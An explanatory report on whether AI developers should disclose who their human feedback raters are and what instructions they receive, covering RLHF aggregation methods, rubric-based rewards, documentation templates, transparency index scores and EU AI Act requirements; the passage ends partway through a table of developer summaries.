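# Requiring AI developers to disclose who their human raters are and what they are told

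## How human feedback pools work and what could be disclosed about them

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. This gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful, accurate or civil, so developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google add a second stage. They pay people to compare, score or write model outputs, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people favoured. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people are called raters, and also annotators, labellers or data workers. A model's human feedback pool is all the raters whose judgements are used to train it.

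Raters' judgements help determine how bluntly a chatbot corrects its user, how much medical detail it offers and which jokes it refuses to tell. This raises the question of whether regulators or auditors should require developers to disclose who their raters are and what instructions they are given. The answer depends a good deal on what developers do with the judgements.

### One judgement from start to finish

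*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the pipeline that the chip maker NVIDIA used for a dataset it gave away.

The company began with written guidelines, which told raters to flag tasks they should not rate, such as those containing someone's personal details. For the rest, raters had to score two responses on five scales, say which they preferred, and justify the choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not an AI tool. For code, they also had to consider whether the response contained enough explanatory comments and followed an established style. For tasks in other languages, they had to mark down a response in the wrong language.

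NVIDIA got its raters through two vendors, companies that recruit, manage and pay raters on a developer's behalf. Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and Translated supplied them for multilingual ones. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific tasks, experience as a software engineer for coding tasks, and fluency for multilingual tasks. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

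Each rater saw a prompt, usually one that a real user had typed into a chatbot, with responses from two different models. The rater compared the responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so a rater who found the responses valid had to prefer one. Three to five raters judged each pair independently.

NVIDIA then dropped any pair for which even one rater had found neither response valid. For the rest, it kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another, discarded the pair if those three still lay more than two points apart, and otherwise took their average, rounded to a whole number. If four raters gave +2, +2, +1 and −3, for example, NVIDIA dropped the −3 and recorded the average of the other three, 1.67, as +2. The final record omits the fourth rater's judgment, though that rater may have been careless or may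 have noticed something the others missed. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among raters (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they credit this partly to the filtering, so the figure is weak evidence of how far the original pool agreed.

About 40,000 pairs remained. NVIDIA used them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score for quality. The reward model then replaced the raters, scoring the main model's answers while a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the main model towards answers with higher scores. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, the main model's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model trained on English-language comparisons, but only to 69.8 with the one trained on multilingual comparisons. Both runs used the same starting model and algorithm, but the raters, the prompts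 and part of the instructions differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the raters alone.

### How many raters become one score

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from work on ranking in the 1950s:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%. In training, the developer already knows what raters chose and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty, which is small when the preferred response already has the higher score. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

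The formula has one score for each response and no term for the rater. If 100 raters compare responses A and B and 70 choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters found the choice close and leaned towards A, or 70 firmly wanted A and 30 firmly wanted B because of their religion, profession or country. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion even when no shared opinion exists. In the second case, a pool with a different mix of the two groups would produce a different gap.

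*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that, when there are more than two responses, Bradley–Terry training merges raters' preferences into exactly the ranking the Borda count would give, assuming unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, ranks each response by the average share of voters who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proved a version for the case where the hidden difference is the rater's identity.

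The way a developer combines ratings can change which response ranks first, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same. For example, suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C, in that order, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of raters, so it averages 60%. B beats A with only 40% but C with everyone, so it averages 70%. Bradley–Terry training ranks B first, as the Borda count would, although a clear majority likes A best. If the developer instead takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do, A wins both its contests and comes first. Neither result is an error, because the methods favor different things. The Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses (its critics say bland ones), while the majority vote favors the larger group's preference.

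The last stage can magnify whatever the earlier ones produced. Developers usually train the main model to earn high rewards while penalising it for drifting too far from where it started. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, this training multiplies the odds of the model producing A rather than B by exp(β(r_A − r_B)), where β sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the penalty. With the same 70–30 split as before, a model that at first produces A and B equally often ends up producing A a little over twice as often as B when β is 1. When β is 5, it produces A about 69 times as often, so it almost never gives the answer that three in ten raters preferred.

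### Rubrics, AI graders and users

By 2026, comparisons were only part of raters' work. According to Longreads, Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of raters for The Verge. The Chinese version of his feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains why the work changed. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for many uses. Programming was the exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies set out to create one by paying professionals a total of billions of dollars to write down what good work contains.

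The resulting document is a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, for a good answer to a particular prompt. One worker in the feature, who goes by Katya, joined several hundred people on a project for the vendor Mercor. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Katya's managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Her next project was closer to the older kind of rating. She scored conversations between a chatbot and real users on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

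The people doing this work increasingly have professional qualifications. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the recruits of Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). OpenAI still has thousands of contractors improving its models, and *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several lost the work for having an AI do it. In such cases, even an accurate list of raters would mislead readers about where the judgements came from.

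Once a rubric exists, an AI grader can apply it in place of human raters. The grader is a model that decides which criteria each output meets, and the share met, with any weights applied, becomes the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment with 402 prompts, each with seven or eight yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. A fifth of the prompts were held back for testing, and a small open model trained on the rest while a Google model graded its outputs. Training went through the prompts five times and produced eight outputs per prompt each time, so the grader applied each criterion about forty times. The grading cost about $12 in total. A criterion acts more like a rule, so writing one gives a person more influence than making a single comparison in the older pipeline, which is one data point among tens of thousands.

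Rubrics may also be written by models rather than people. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models used existing reference answers to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on one kind of machine-written rubric did better on 500 health questions than a model trained on another kind. Both were tested with expert-written rubrics, but no model in the comparison was trained on them, so the result does not show that experts are unnecessary. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), much of this research assumes that machine-written rubrics are about as informative as expert-written ones, but this remains an open question in professions where experts disagree about the right answer.

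*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that developers also use rubric-guided rewards and related methods in large-scale training. People still compare outputs too, and their choices sometimes help produce rubrics. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of research reports. At least three people judged each pair, and a majority vote decided the label. Their choices then helped train a model to write rubrics.

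Ordinary users make up another part of the pool. Chat products commonly invite them to mark a reply with a thumb up or down. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) expected cost to push developers towards free data from users, which could be biased or deliberately corrupted. Users who rate replies work for no vendor and follow no guidelines, and the developer may know little about who they are, so a disclosure rule written for paid raters would miss them.

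### Four things a developer could disclose

A developer could disclose its raters' demographics, credentials and instructions, and the vendor that recruits and pays them. Demographics, such as age, sex, nationality and politics, would be reported as totals for the pool, not for each person. Credentials are degrees, professional experience, language skills and any tests raters had to pass. Instructions are all the guidance raters get on what to prefer, including guidelines, rubrics, worked examples and reference answers. The choice of vendor can affect the data as well as the workers, because vendors screen and train raters differently.

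NVIDIA published something under every heading: the raters' countries for each type of task, the entry requirements, the guidelines and the names of both vendors. This shows that disclosure is feasible, at least for a company that wanted other people to use its data, though a company selling access to its model has different incentives.

When an AI grader does the scoring, the same items apply to the people who wrote the rubrics or the reference answers behind them. Casper and colleagues point out that AI feedback still depends on humans, because people write the grader's prompts and the grader learned from human data. A developer that reported only on the people making comparisons could leave out those with the most influence over its model.

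The four items also leave out several things on the list that Casper and colleagues propose for auditors, including how the developer chose the examples for rating, how it checked quality, and whether its reward model treats disagreement as noise. How the model treats disagreement determines whether A or B wins in the example of the sixty and the forty raters, and a description of the raters would not reveal it.

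### What the raters are for

How much an outsider could learn from any of these facts depends on the job the raters are doing. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible jobs, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who cannot judge every output themselves. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to defer to a rater who disagrees with them. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

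Raters who give evidence know something that the designers do not, so it is irrational for designers to ignore them. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, in which case expertise qualifies a rater. It may also concern what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. The simplest method then is to sample the community, as a pollster would. Coyne places Anthropic's early work here because the company let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by whether they agreed.

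Authority is the most demanding role. Raters in this role resemble a small legislature, whose decisions count because of whom its members represent, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne thinks a lone rater could never have this authority, but a group might if the developer drew it at random or made it representative of the public, and agreed to be bound by its decisions. He recommends this role for questions such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. For matters of style, where he thinks a company is entitled to its own taste, he recommends extension. A developer may therefore need raters in different roles for different purposes.

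The roles also call for different checks. Testing raters against the designers' own answers makes sense when they serve as an extension of the designers. Agreement among raters is a sensible test in that role or when they provide evidence about facts, but not when they are there to reflect a divided public. NVIDIA's filter, which removed dissenting ratings and the most disputed pairs, therefore suits a pool choosing the better piece of code, but not one meant to represent public disagreement.

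Coyne writes for the designers of these systems, not for regulators, so the implications for disclosure here are inferences from his scheme, not his own claims. If raters extend the designers' judgement, the instructions matter most, because they contain the judgement that raters are supposed to reproduce. If raters supply evidence, an outsider needs to know their credentials when the question is factual, and how they were sampled when it concerns a community's views. If raters hold authority, their demographics are essential, because an outsider most needs to know whether the pool represents the people it speaks for. In all three cases, disclosing the vendor's name lets an auditor know whom to ask for the other information.

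The inference is weakest for extension, because instructions never settle everything. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and as Coyne notes, a rater could read that as a question about company policy, community standards or their own conscience. Vaguer instructions make the result depend more on who reads them, which strengthens the case for also knowing the raters' backgrounds.

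Developers may also misdescribe the raters' role. Coyne warns of companies that present their raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public while still selecting and correcting them to match the designers' views. The raters then appear responsible for harmful outputs when the company still is. Disclosing raters' demographics and degrees would not expose this, and might even make the false description more convincing. Disclosing their instructions could, because instructions to choose the answer that best fits company policy are hard to reconcile with a claim that the raters speak for the public.

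## Documentation templates and what developers disclose voluntarily

Researchers were asking for information about raters before ChatGPT existed. From 2018 onwards they proposed documentation templates, standard lists of questions for the maker of a dataset or model to answer. They couldn't make anyone use these templates. The record of voluntary answers matters because regulators have less reason to compel disclosure if researchers and companies already answer such questions freely.

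### What the templates ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes a document for each dataset, modelled on the sheets that describe an electronic component's characteristics and recommended uses. The aim is for dataset creators to reflect on their choices, and for users to know enough to decide whether a dataset suits their purpose. The questions range from why the dataset was created to who will maintain it. The main question about the workers is who collected the data (students, crowdworkers or contractors, for example) and how much they earned.

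In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) worry about language technology that works badly for people whose speech is missing from the data. A data statement should help readers judge how far a result will generalise and what biases a system may carry. It covers raters because people's social position affects how they perceive language. Bender and Friedman also ask about the people who wrote the raters' guidelines, which matters more now that developers also train on rubrics.

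Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) wrote the *CrowdWorkSheets* template for people who commission ratings from crowdworkers, who take on small tasks through online platforms. The researchers argue that raters are not interchangeable, because identity and experience affect how people judge subjective questions. Dataset builders make many choices that bear on this but often don't record them. The template covers those choices in order, from wording the task and selecting raters to analysing their answers and releasing the data.

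Casper and colleagues' 2023 list is the only one of the four written for RLHF. They argue that disclosure would show what safety checks a developer normally makes, give outsiders a way to hold the developer to account, and help researchers track progress on RLHF's known problems. They suggest showing the details privately to auditors where publishing them might help someone misuse the technology.

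| Item | *Datasheets for Datasets* | *Data Statements* | *CrowdWorkSheets* | Casper and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | No question about raters | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of raters and guideline writers | Any totals for the pool, their role in selection, and whether the pool includes communities the model may affect | No separate item, but asks about the risk of biased raters |
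| Credentials | Only the type of worker | Training in linguistics or another relevant discipline | Which perspectives the task should favour or exclude, and how the builder found or screened them | How the developer selected and trained raters, and the risk of incompetent or malicious ones |
| Instructions | No request for the text | No request for the text | The exact instructions, and how the builder chose and tested the wording | The type of feedback (comparisons or scores, for example), but not the text |
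| Vendor | Who collected the data and their pay | No question | The platform, the reasons for choosing it, and pay | No separate item |
| Quality and disagreement | General question about errors and noise | No question | How the builder judged quality, what raters disagreed about, and how individual answers became final labels | Quality checks, consistency between raters, and how the reward model treats disagreement |

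*CrowdWorkSheets* comes closest to covering everything and is the only template that requests the instructions word for word. A developer could answer every item on Casper and colleagues' list without giving the raters' nationalities, the text of the guidelines or the vendor's name. Separate templates cover pay and conditions. One from the nonprofit Partnership on AI (2024) includes questions on how a company tests its instructions and how workers can contest rejected work.

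Datasheets, data statements and *CrowdWorkSheets* all suit datasets that are shared with others. A researcher choosing between two public datasets wants to know what is in them and can pick the better documented one. Developers of commercial chatbots mostly keep their preference comparisons private, so, unlike NVIDIA, they have no outside users who would want a datasheet.

### What researchers report about their raters

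The largest measurement of reporting comes from academic research on language technology. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's leading scholarly society. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker", then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and fill in a form with 26 categories. The resulting data cover 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. A task means people following one set of instructions on one set of data, so a paper may contain several.

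To check Gemini's answers, twelve researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers and settled their disagreements through discussion. Gemini's answers matched the agreed ones about as well as the researchers' answers had matched one another before the discussion. The table gives the reporting rates for five details and the agreement on each, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

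| Detail | Tasks for which the paper reports it | Agreement between human coders | Agreement between Gemini and the settled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90.4% | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Expertise | 86.5% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Training | 18.7% | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The two high figures can include papers that disclose little. A paper gets credit for recruitment if it places its raters in a broad group, such as crowdworkers or the paper's own authors, even if it doesn't name the platform or vendor. The form also has an expertise category for tasks that need no special knowledge, and this seems to count as reporting expertise even if the paper gives no details about its raters' backgrounds. Coders agreed poorly on expertise, though some of the disagreement was about the level of expertise rather than whether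 the paper had mentioned it.

The standard for released guidelines was stricter. Coders were to answer yes only if someone could realistically repeat the work from the materials provided. Even trained readers often disagreed about whether a paper met this standard, so 34.1% is a rough figure. Likewise, if a rule merely told developers to "disclose instructions", a regulator and a developer could easily disagree about whether a two-paragraph summary complied.

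All these rates are probably somewhat high for the field, because the search terms favoured papers that draw attention to their human raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their collection with a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years. Where the two differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points, although a few gaps reached 16 or 18. They also point out that a missing detail shows only that it was not reported, so raters may have had training that the paper never mentions.

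Raters' identities matter most for subjective topics such as hate speech, humour and political stance. Papers on these topics described their raters' demographics and language background somewhat more often than other papers did, but their overall reporting was no more complete. Fewer than 35% stated whether raters were native speakers. The researchers coded 72 tasks by hand and found no report of the raters' political orientation for any of them.

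The purpose of the work made a clearer difference. Throughout the period, authors who used raters to build a dataset reported considerably more about them than authors who used raters to judge a model's outputs. The second group more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Judging outputs is closer to the preference comparisons used in RLHF. The pattern fits the idea that people document their raters when they expect others to reuse the data, although Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not test this.

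### Whether a checklist helped

In 2022 the ACL introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors to reflect on their data, their use of raters and the ethics of their work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved afterwards. They scored each task by the share of applicable details that its paper reports. They left out details that didn't apply to a task, such as agreement between raters when there was only one, and added five demographic details for tasks on subjective topics.

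They then used an interrupted time-series design, which extends the earlier trend past the date of a change and compares this forecast with what happened. The equation is:

score = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t × D)

Here t counts years from 2022, and D is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. The yearly improvement before the checklist is b, the immediate jump in 2022 is c, and the change in the yearly improvement is d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores had risen by three points a year to reach 50 in 2021. The forecast would be 53 for 2022 and 62 for 2025. If the actual scores in those years were 55 and 58, c would be 2, and d would be −2 because the yearly gain had fallen from three points to one.

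The real scores followed a similar pattern. They rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, jumped slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist substantially improved scores right away.

This is weak evidence that the checklist failed, because the forecast may be wrong. It extends a line through only four years of data, and no score can exceed 100%, so the rise had to slow eventually. It is also unclear when any effect of the checklist would have begun. The ACL adapted its checklist from one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had used in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. Individual ACL conferences adopted the checklist at different times, while also changing how they ran peer review. The analysis also had no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist.

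A change in the mix of studies cannot fully explain why reporting levelled off. Studies that use raters to judge model outputs report less and became much more common after 2022, which might have lowered the average, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting levelled off at about the same time among dataset-building studies. They also found that scores at different venues converged. EMNLP, one of the ACL's large conferences, scored high throughout, while the main ACL conference and its North American counterpart started much lower and caught up. The checklist may have helped to spread a common standard without raising the highest scores.

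Academic authors have incentives that companies lack to report these details. Peer reviewers can object to a missing detail, and other researchers benefit from being able to repeat the work. Even so, about two-thirds of tasks came without usable guidelines.

### What the Transparency Index asks companies

The best evidence on what companies disclose comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure about the developer's flagship model. Seven developers wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. All 13 had a chance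 to respond to their scores.

Three of the indicators concern new human-generated data, a category that includes raters' judgements:

- **Sources:** the five largest sources of such data, for example an in-house team or a named vendor.
- **Instructions:** what the developer tells each source to do.
- **Labour practices:** how much the workers earn, which countries have at least a quarter of them, and what protections they have.

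These indicators cover the vendor and the instructions, but leave out credentials and almost all demographics. Under the instructions indicator, a developer whose vendor manages the raters has to disclose only what it told the vendor. The vendor may add its own guidelines, tests and examples before the work reaches a rater, and the developer can earn the point without disclosing them.

The three indicators belong to a group of twelve on data acquisition, where the average score was 31%. The average was 67% for model behaviour policy, which includes what a model may do and how it should respond. Developers were therefore much more willing to describe the behaviour they wanted than the data they used to produce it. Most of the twelve indicators concern other topics, including web crawling, licensed data and machine-generated data, so the 31% does not measure disclosure about raters specifically.

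Three companies also raise that average substantially. IBM scored 100%, AI21 Labs 92% and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, 58%. The other ten averaged 15%. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 23%.

### How companies scored on raters

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes individual company reports that give each developer's scores and the reasons for them.

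| Company | Sources | Instructions | Labour practices | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stated that it acquired no new human-generated data |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 1 | Summarised its instructions and said it did not know its suppliers' labour practices |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | Entered "Not disclosed" for all three |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | Earned no points on data acquisition |

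An outsider therefore can't learn anything about IBM's raters from its perfect score. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company said it "did not acquire net new human-generated data" and that the questions on instructions and labour did not apply. If true, that is a proper and useful answer. But under the index's rules, data is new only if the developer acquired it specifically to build the model, and existing collections of preference comparisons count as public datasets. In the same report, IBM lists a company called Scale, presumably the rater vendor Scale AI, among the suppliers of its licensed data. IBM also used models from Mistral and Microsoft to generate training data, and human feedback may have influenced those models. IBM could therefore have relied on many people's judgements without having any raters to report.

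Writer disclosed more about its raters in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. The company says they used a structured rubric to rank outputs by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with what the user wanted, and received detailed onboarding and feedback on their early work. Raters on financial tasks had to know accounting, while medical and legal specialists handled work in their own fields. Readers can see what expertise Writer sought and roughly what it valued, but the report does not include the rubric, so they cannot tell what raters had to do when a helpful answer was less accurate. Writer reports 20 million pairs of alignment data, compared with about 40,000 in NVIDIA's dataset, but does not say how many of its pairs were ranked by people.

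Writer lost the point for sources because it listed web content and data partnerships but did not clearly identify where its new human data came from. It earned the point for labour practices by saying that it was "not aware" of the practices at the third parties whose employees produced its data. Under the scoring rules, a company that had never asked what its raters were paid would earn the point by saying so, but a company that knew their wages and kept them secret would not.

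In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI says in general terms that its training data includes information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", so its three zeros do not mean that it has no raters. It declined to say where this information came from, what the trainers had to do or how much they earned.

Less detail is available on the other companies. AI21 Labs earned eleven of the twelve points on data acquisition, so it must have earned at least two of the three for human-generated data. Google and Meta earned four points each, Anthropic three, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek two each. Wan and colleagues list instructions for creating data among the subjects on which Meta had stopped disclosing information.

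The index also generally awards the point when a contract prohibits disclosure, provided that the developer is clear about the obligation. IBM benefited from this on another indicator when it said that contractual terms prevented it from revealing what it paid Webhose, a supplier of licensed data. Wan and colleagues adopted the rule after talking to companies, because other parties hold some of the information. A developer that rents computers, for instance, may depend on the cloud provider for energy figures. This justification is weaker for information about raters. The developer is the vendor's customer and helps write the contract, so it could ask for the information and for permission to publish it. Under the rule, it can instead agree to a secrecy clause and then cite that clause as its reason for not disclosing.

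### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

Some evidence supports relying on voluntary norms. Academic reporting was improving before the ACL had a checklist. In 2024, when companies were first asked to write their own reports for the index, every company scored in both years disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Human labour was among the subjects on which they revealed the most, although several companies revealed that they used none. In 2025, IBM raised its total score from 64 to 95, and Writer raised its score from 56 to 72. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can disclose a great deal under current conditions, though those conditions do not force them to.

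The improvement did not last across the industry, where the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop reflects a harder test, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Participation is easier to compare, and it fell too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted submitted reports in 2024 and 30% did in 2025. NVIDIA declined in 2025, even though it documented the raters behind its public dataset that year, so a company's openness about one dataset evidently doesn't predict what it will disclose elsewhere.

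The type of customer a company sells to may explain much of the difference in what companies disclose. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the inputs to their models, such as data and computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants assurances about how the model was made. Someone using a chatbot at home has little use for a list of data sources and no contract to negotiate. If this explanation is right, voluntary disclosure will be weakest for mass-market chatbots, even though their raters' preferences affect the most people.

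These scores describe flagship models of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which developers have since replaced. Wan and colleagues expected the 2026 edition to show more openness about training data because EU law now requires a public summary of it. Any such improvement would be due to the law rather than voluntary norms. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 lists "human-generated text" among the model's training data.

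On the evidence up to 2025, voluntary norms do not produce enough information about the raters behind the most widely used models. A few companies with a commercial reason to disclose give full answers, and most of the others disclose little. A legal requirement might not work better. The ACL's checklist was a formal prompt and had no clear effect, and a law that accepted vague answers could fail in the same way. A law that copied the index's scoring rules would fail more completely, because a developer could comply by signing a secrecy clause with its vendor or by never asking who the raters were.

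## What current law requires developers to say about raters

The European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, requires developers to disclose some information about their raters. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. The official forms for both mention raters only in passing. China's rules are older and go further on what raters are told, while California's barely mention raters.

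### The form for regulators

The Act requires developers to document how they obtained and selected their data. An annex adds details, such as how they cleaned the data and looked for biases, but doesn't mention labelling. The commitment that covers raters' work is in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying. Signatories must document everything listed in the *Model Documentation Form*, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data".

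That phrase is part of an entry with a recommended length of 300 words. In the same entry, the developer must also explain how it obtained and selected its training, testing and validation data, how it generated any synthetic data and, in some cases, how it acquired the rights to other companies' data. If it gave these three subjects and its raters equal space, it would have about 75 words for the raters. It could name two vendors and state one requirement for becoming a rater, but it couldn't reproduce its rater instructions.

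The form doesn't define "resources", which could mean people, vendors, software or guidelines. A developer might reasonably write that trained internal and external staff followed detailed guidelines, and a regulator who wanted to know more would have to ask again.

Another entry covers the main stages of training. The form's sample answer describes a model that was trained on a dataset of human preferences for ten passes "to align the model with human values". The answer does not identify whose preferences these were, so a developer that followed it closely could omit this too.

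The developer keeps this information until the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asks for it. National authorities must request it through the AI Office. Under the Code (available as the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*), the Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary at the time. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers must keep old versions of the information for ten years after a model's release, so an investigator could in principle compare what a company recorded about its raters before and after a change in the model's behaviour.

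Companies that build products on a model receive parts of the form, including the entry on data cleaning but not the one on labelling. They can ask for further information if they need it to understand what the model can and can't do. A firm making hospital software might ask whether doctors had rated the model's medical answers. The developer would normally have 14 days to reply, but could invoke trade secrecy.

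The Code is voluntary, and Meta reports that it hasn't signed. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it hasn't promised to document its labelling methods in the form's terms. The AI Office can demand any additional information it needs to check a developer's compliance, so it could ask Meta about raters, but it would have less reason to expect a prepared answer. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

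### The summary for the public

Signatories and non-signatories must both provide the public summary, even for open-source models. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Under the notice, the summary covers every stage of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning", so a developer can't omit preference comparisons on the ground that they came after the main training.

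Section 2.6 of the template covers data that doesn't fit the earlier categories. The Commission's examples include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and human-generated data used in reinforcement learning. The developer has to say whether it used other sources and, if so, describe them in a narrative. The template sets no minimum length for this description and has no separate questions about the people, their instructions or their employer.

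Human feedback can also belong elsewhere in the summary, depending on how the developer got it.

| Source of the judgements | Section | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Raters working on the developer's behalf | 2.6 | A narrative description |
| A dataset that anyone can download | 2.1 | The name if the dataset is "large", otherwise a general description |
| A private dataset from another company | 2.2.2 | The name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
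| Users of the developer's products | 2.4 | Whether it used their data, and from which products |
| An AI grader | 2.5 | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about it |

The rule on public datasets relies on size, which is a poor measure of a dataset's influence. Developers must name only large datasets, meaning those that exceed 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text, that they used. If each of the about 40,000 comparisons in NVIDIA's public collection took up 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the collection would contain 80 million tokens. A developer that used a trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 30 billion tokens, so it could train its reward model entirely on comparisons by NVIDIA's raters without naming the dataset.

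Rubrics fit the template even less well. When an AI grader applies criteria that doctors wrote, Section 2.5 requires the developer to identify the grader, but not to disclose anything about the criteria or the doctors. Section 2.6 might cover the rubric as human-generated data, although the Commission's examples don't include rubrics.

The template's main purpose explains some of these gaps. The Act requires the summary largely so that copyright holders and others can find out whether a developer used their material and enforce their rights. A novelist needs to know which websites a company copied, but doesn't need to know who compared two chatbot answers. The Commission also wants companies building on a model to be able to assess the diversity of its data, and researchers to be able to evaluate its limitations. Information about raters would serve both purposes, so the Commission could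 expand Section 2.6 without giving the summary a new purpose.

Taken literally, the form and the summary cover the four items as follows.

| Item | *Model Documentation Form* | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | No question about raters, only about the geography and language of the data | No question about raters, only about demographic features of the data where relevant and readily available |
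| Credentials | Possibly, as part of "resources" | No specific question |
| Instructions | Possibly a short account, as part of "methods" | No specific question |
| Vendor | Possibly, as part of "resources" | No specific question about commissioned raters |

### What five developers wrote

Developers have so much discretion over the narrative in Section 2.6 that its value depends on what they choose to write. Five summaries from the summer of 2026 show the range: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

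| Developer | Answer under Section 2.6 | Signs of human feedback elsewhere in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI and its vendors create data, sometimes with "experienced professionals" | "Human-generated text" in the training data |
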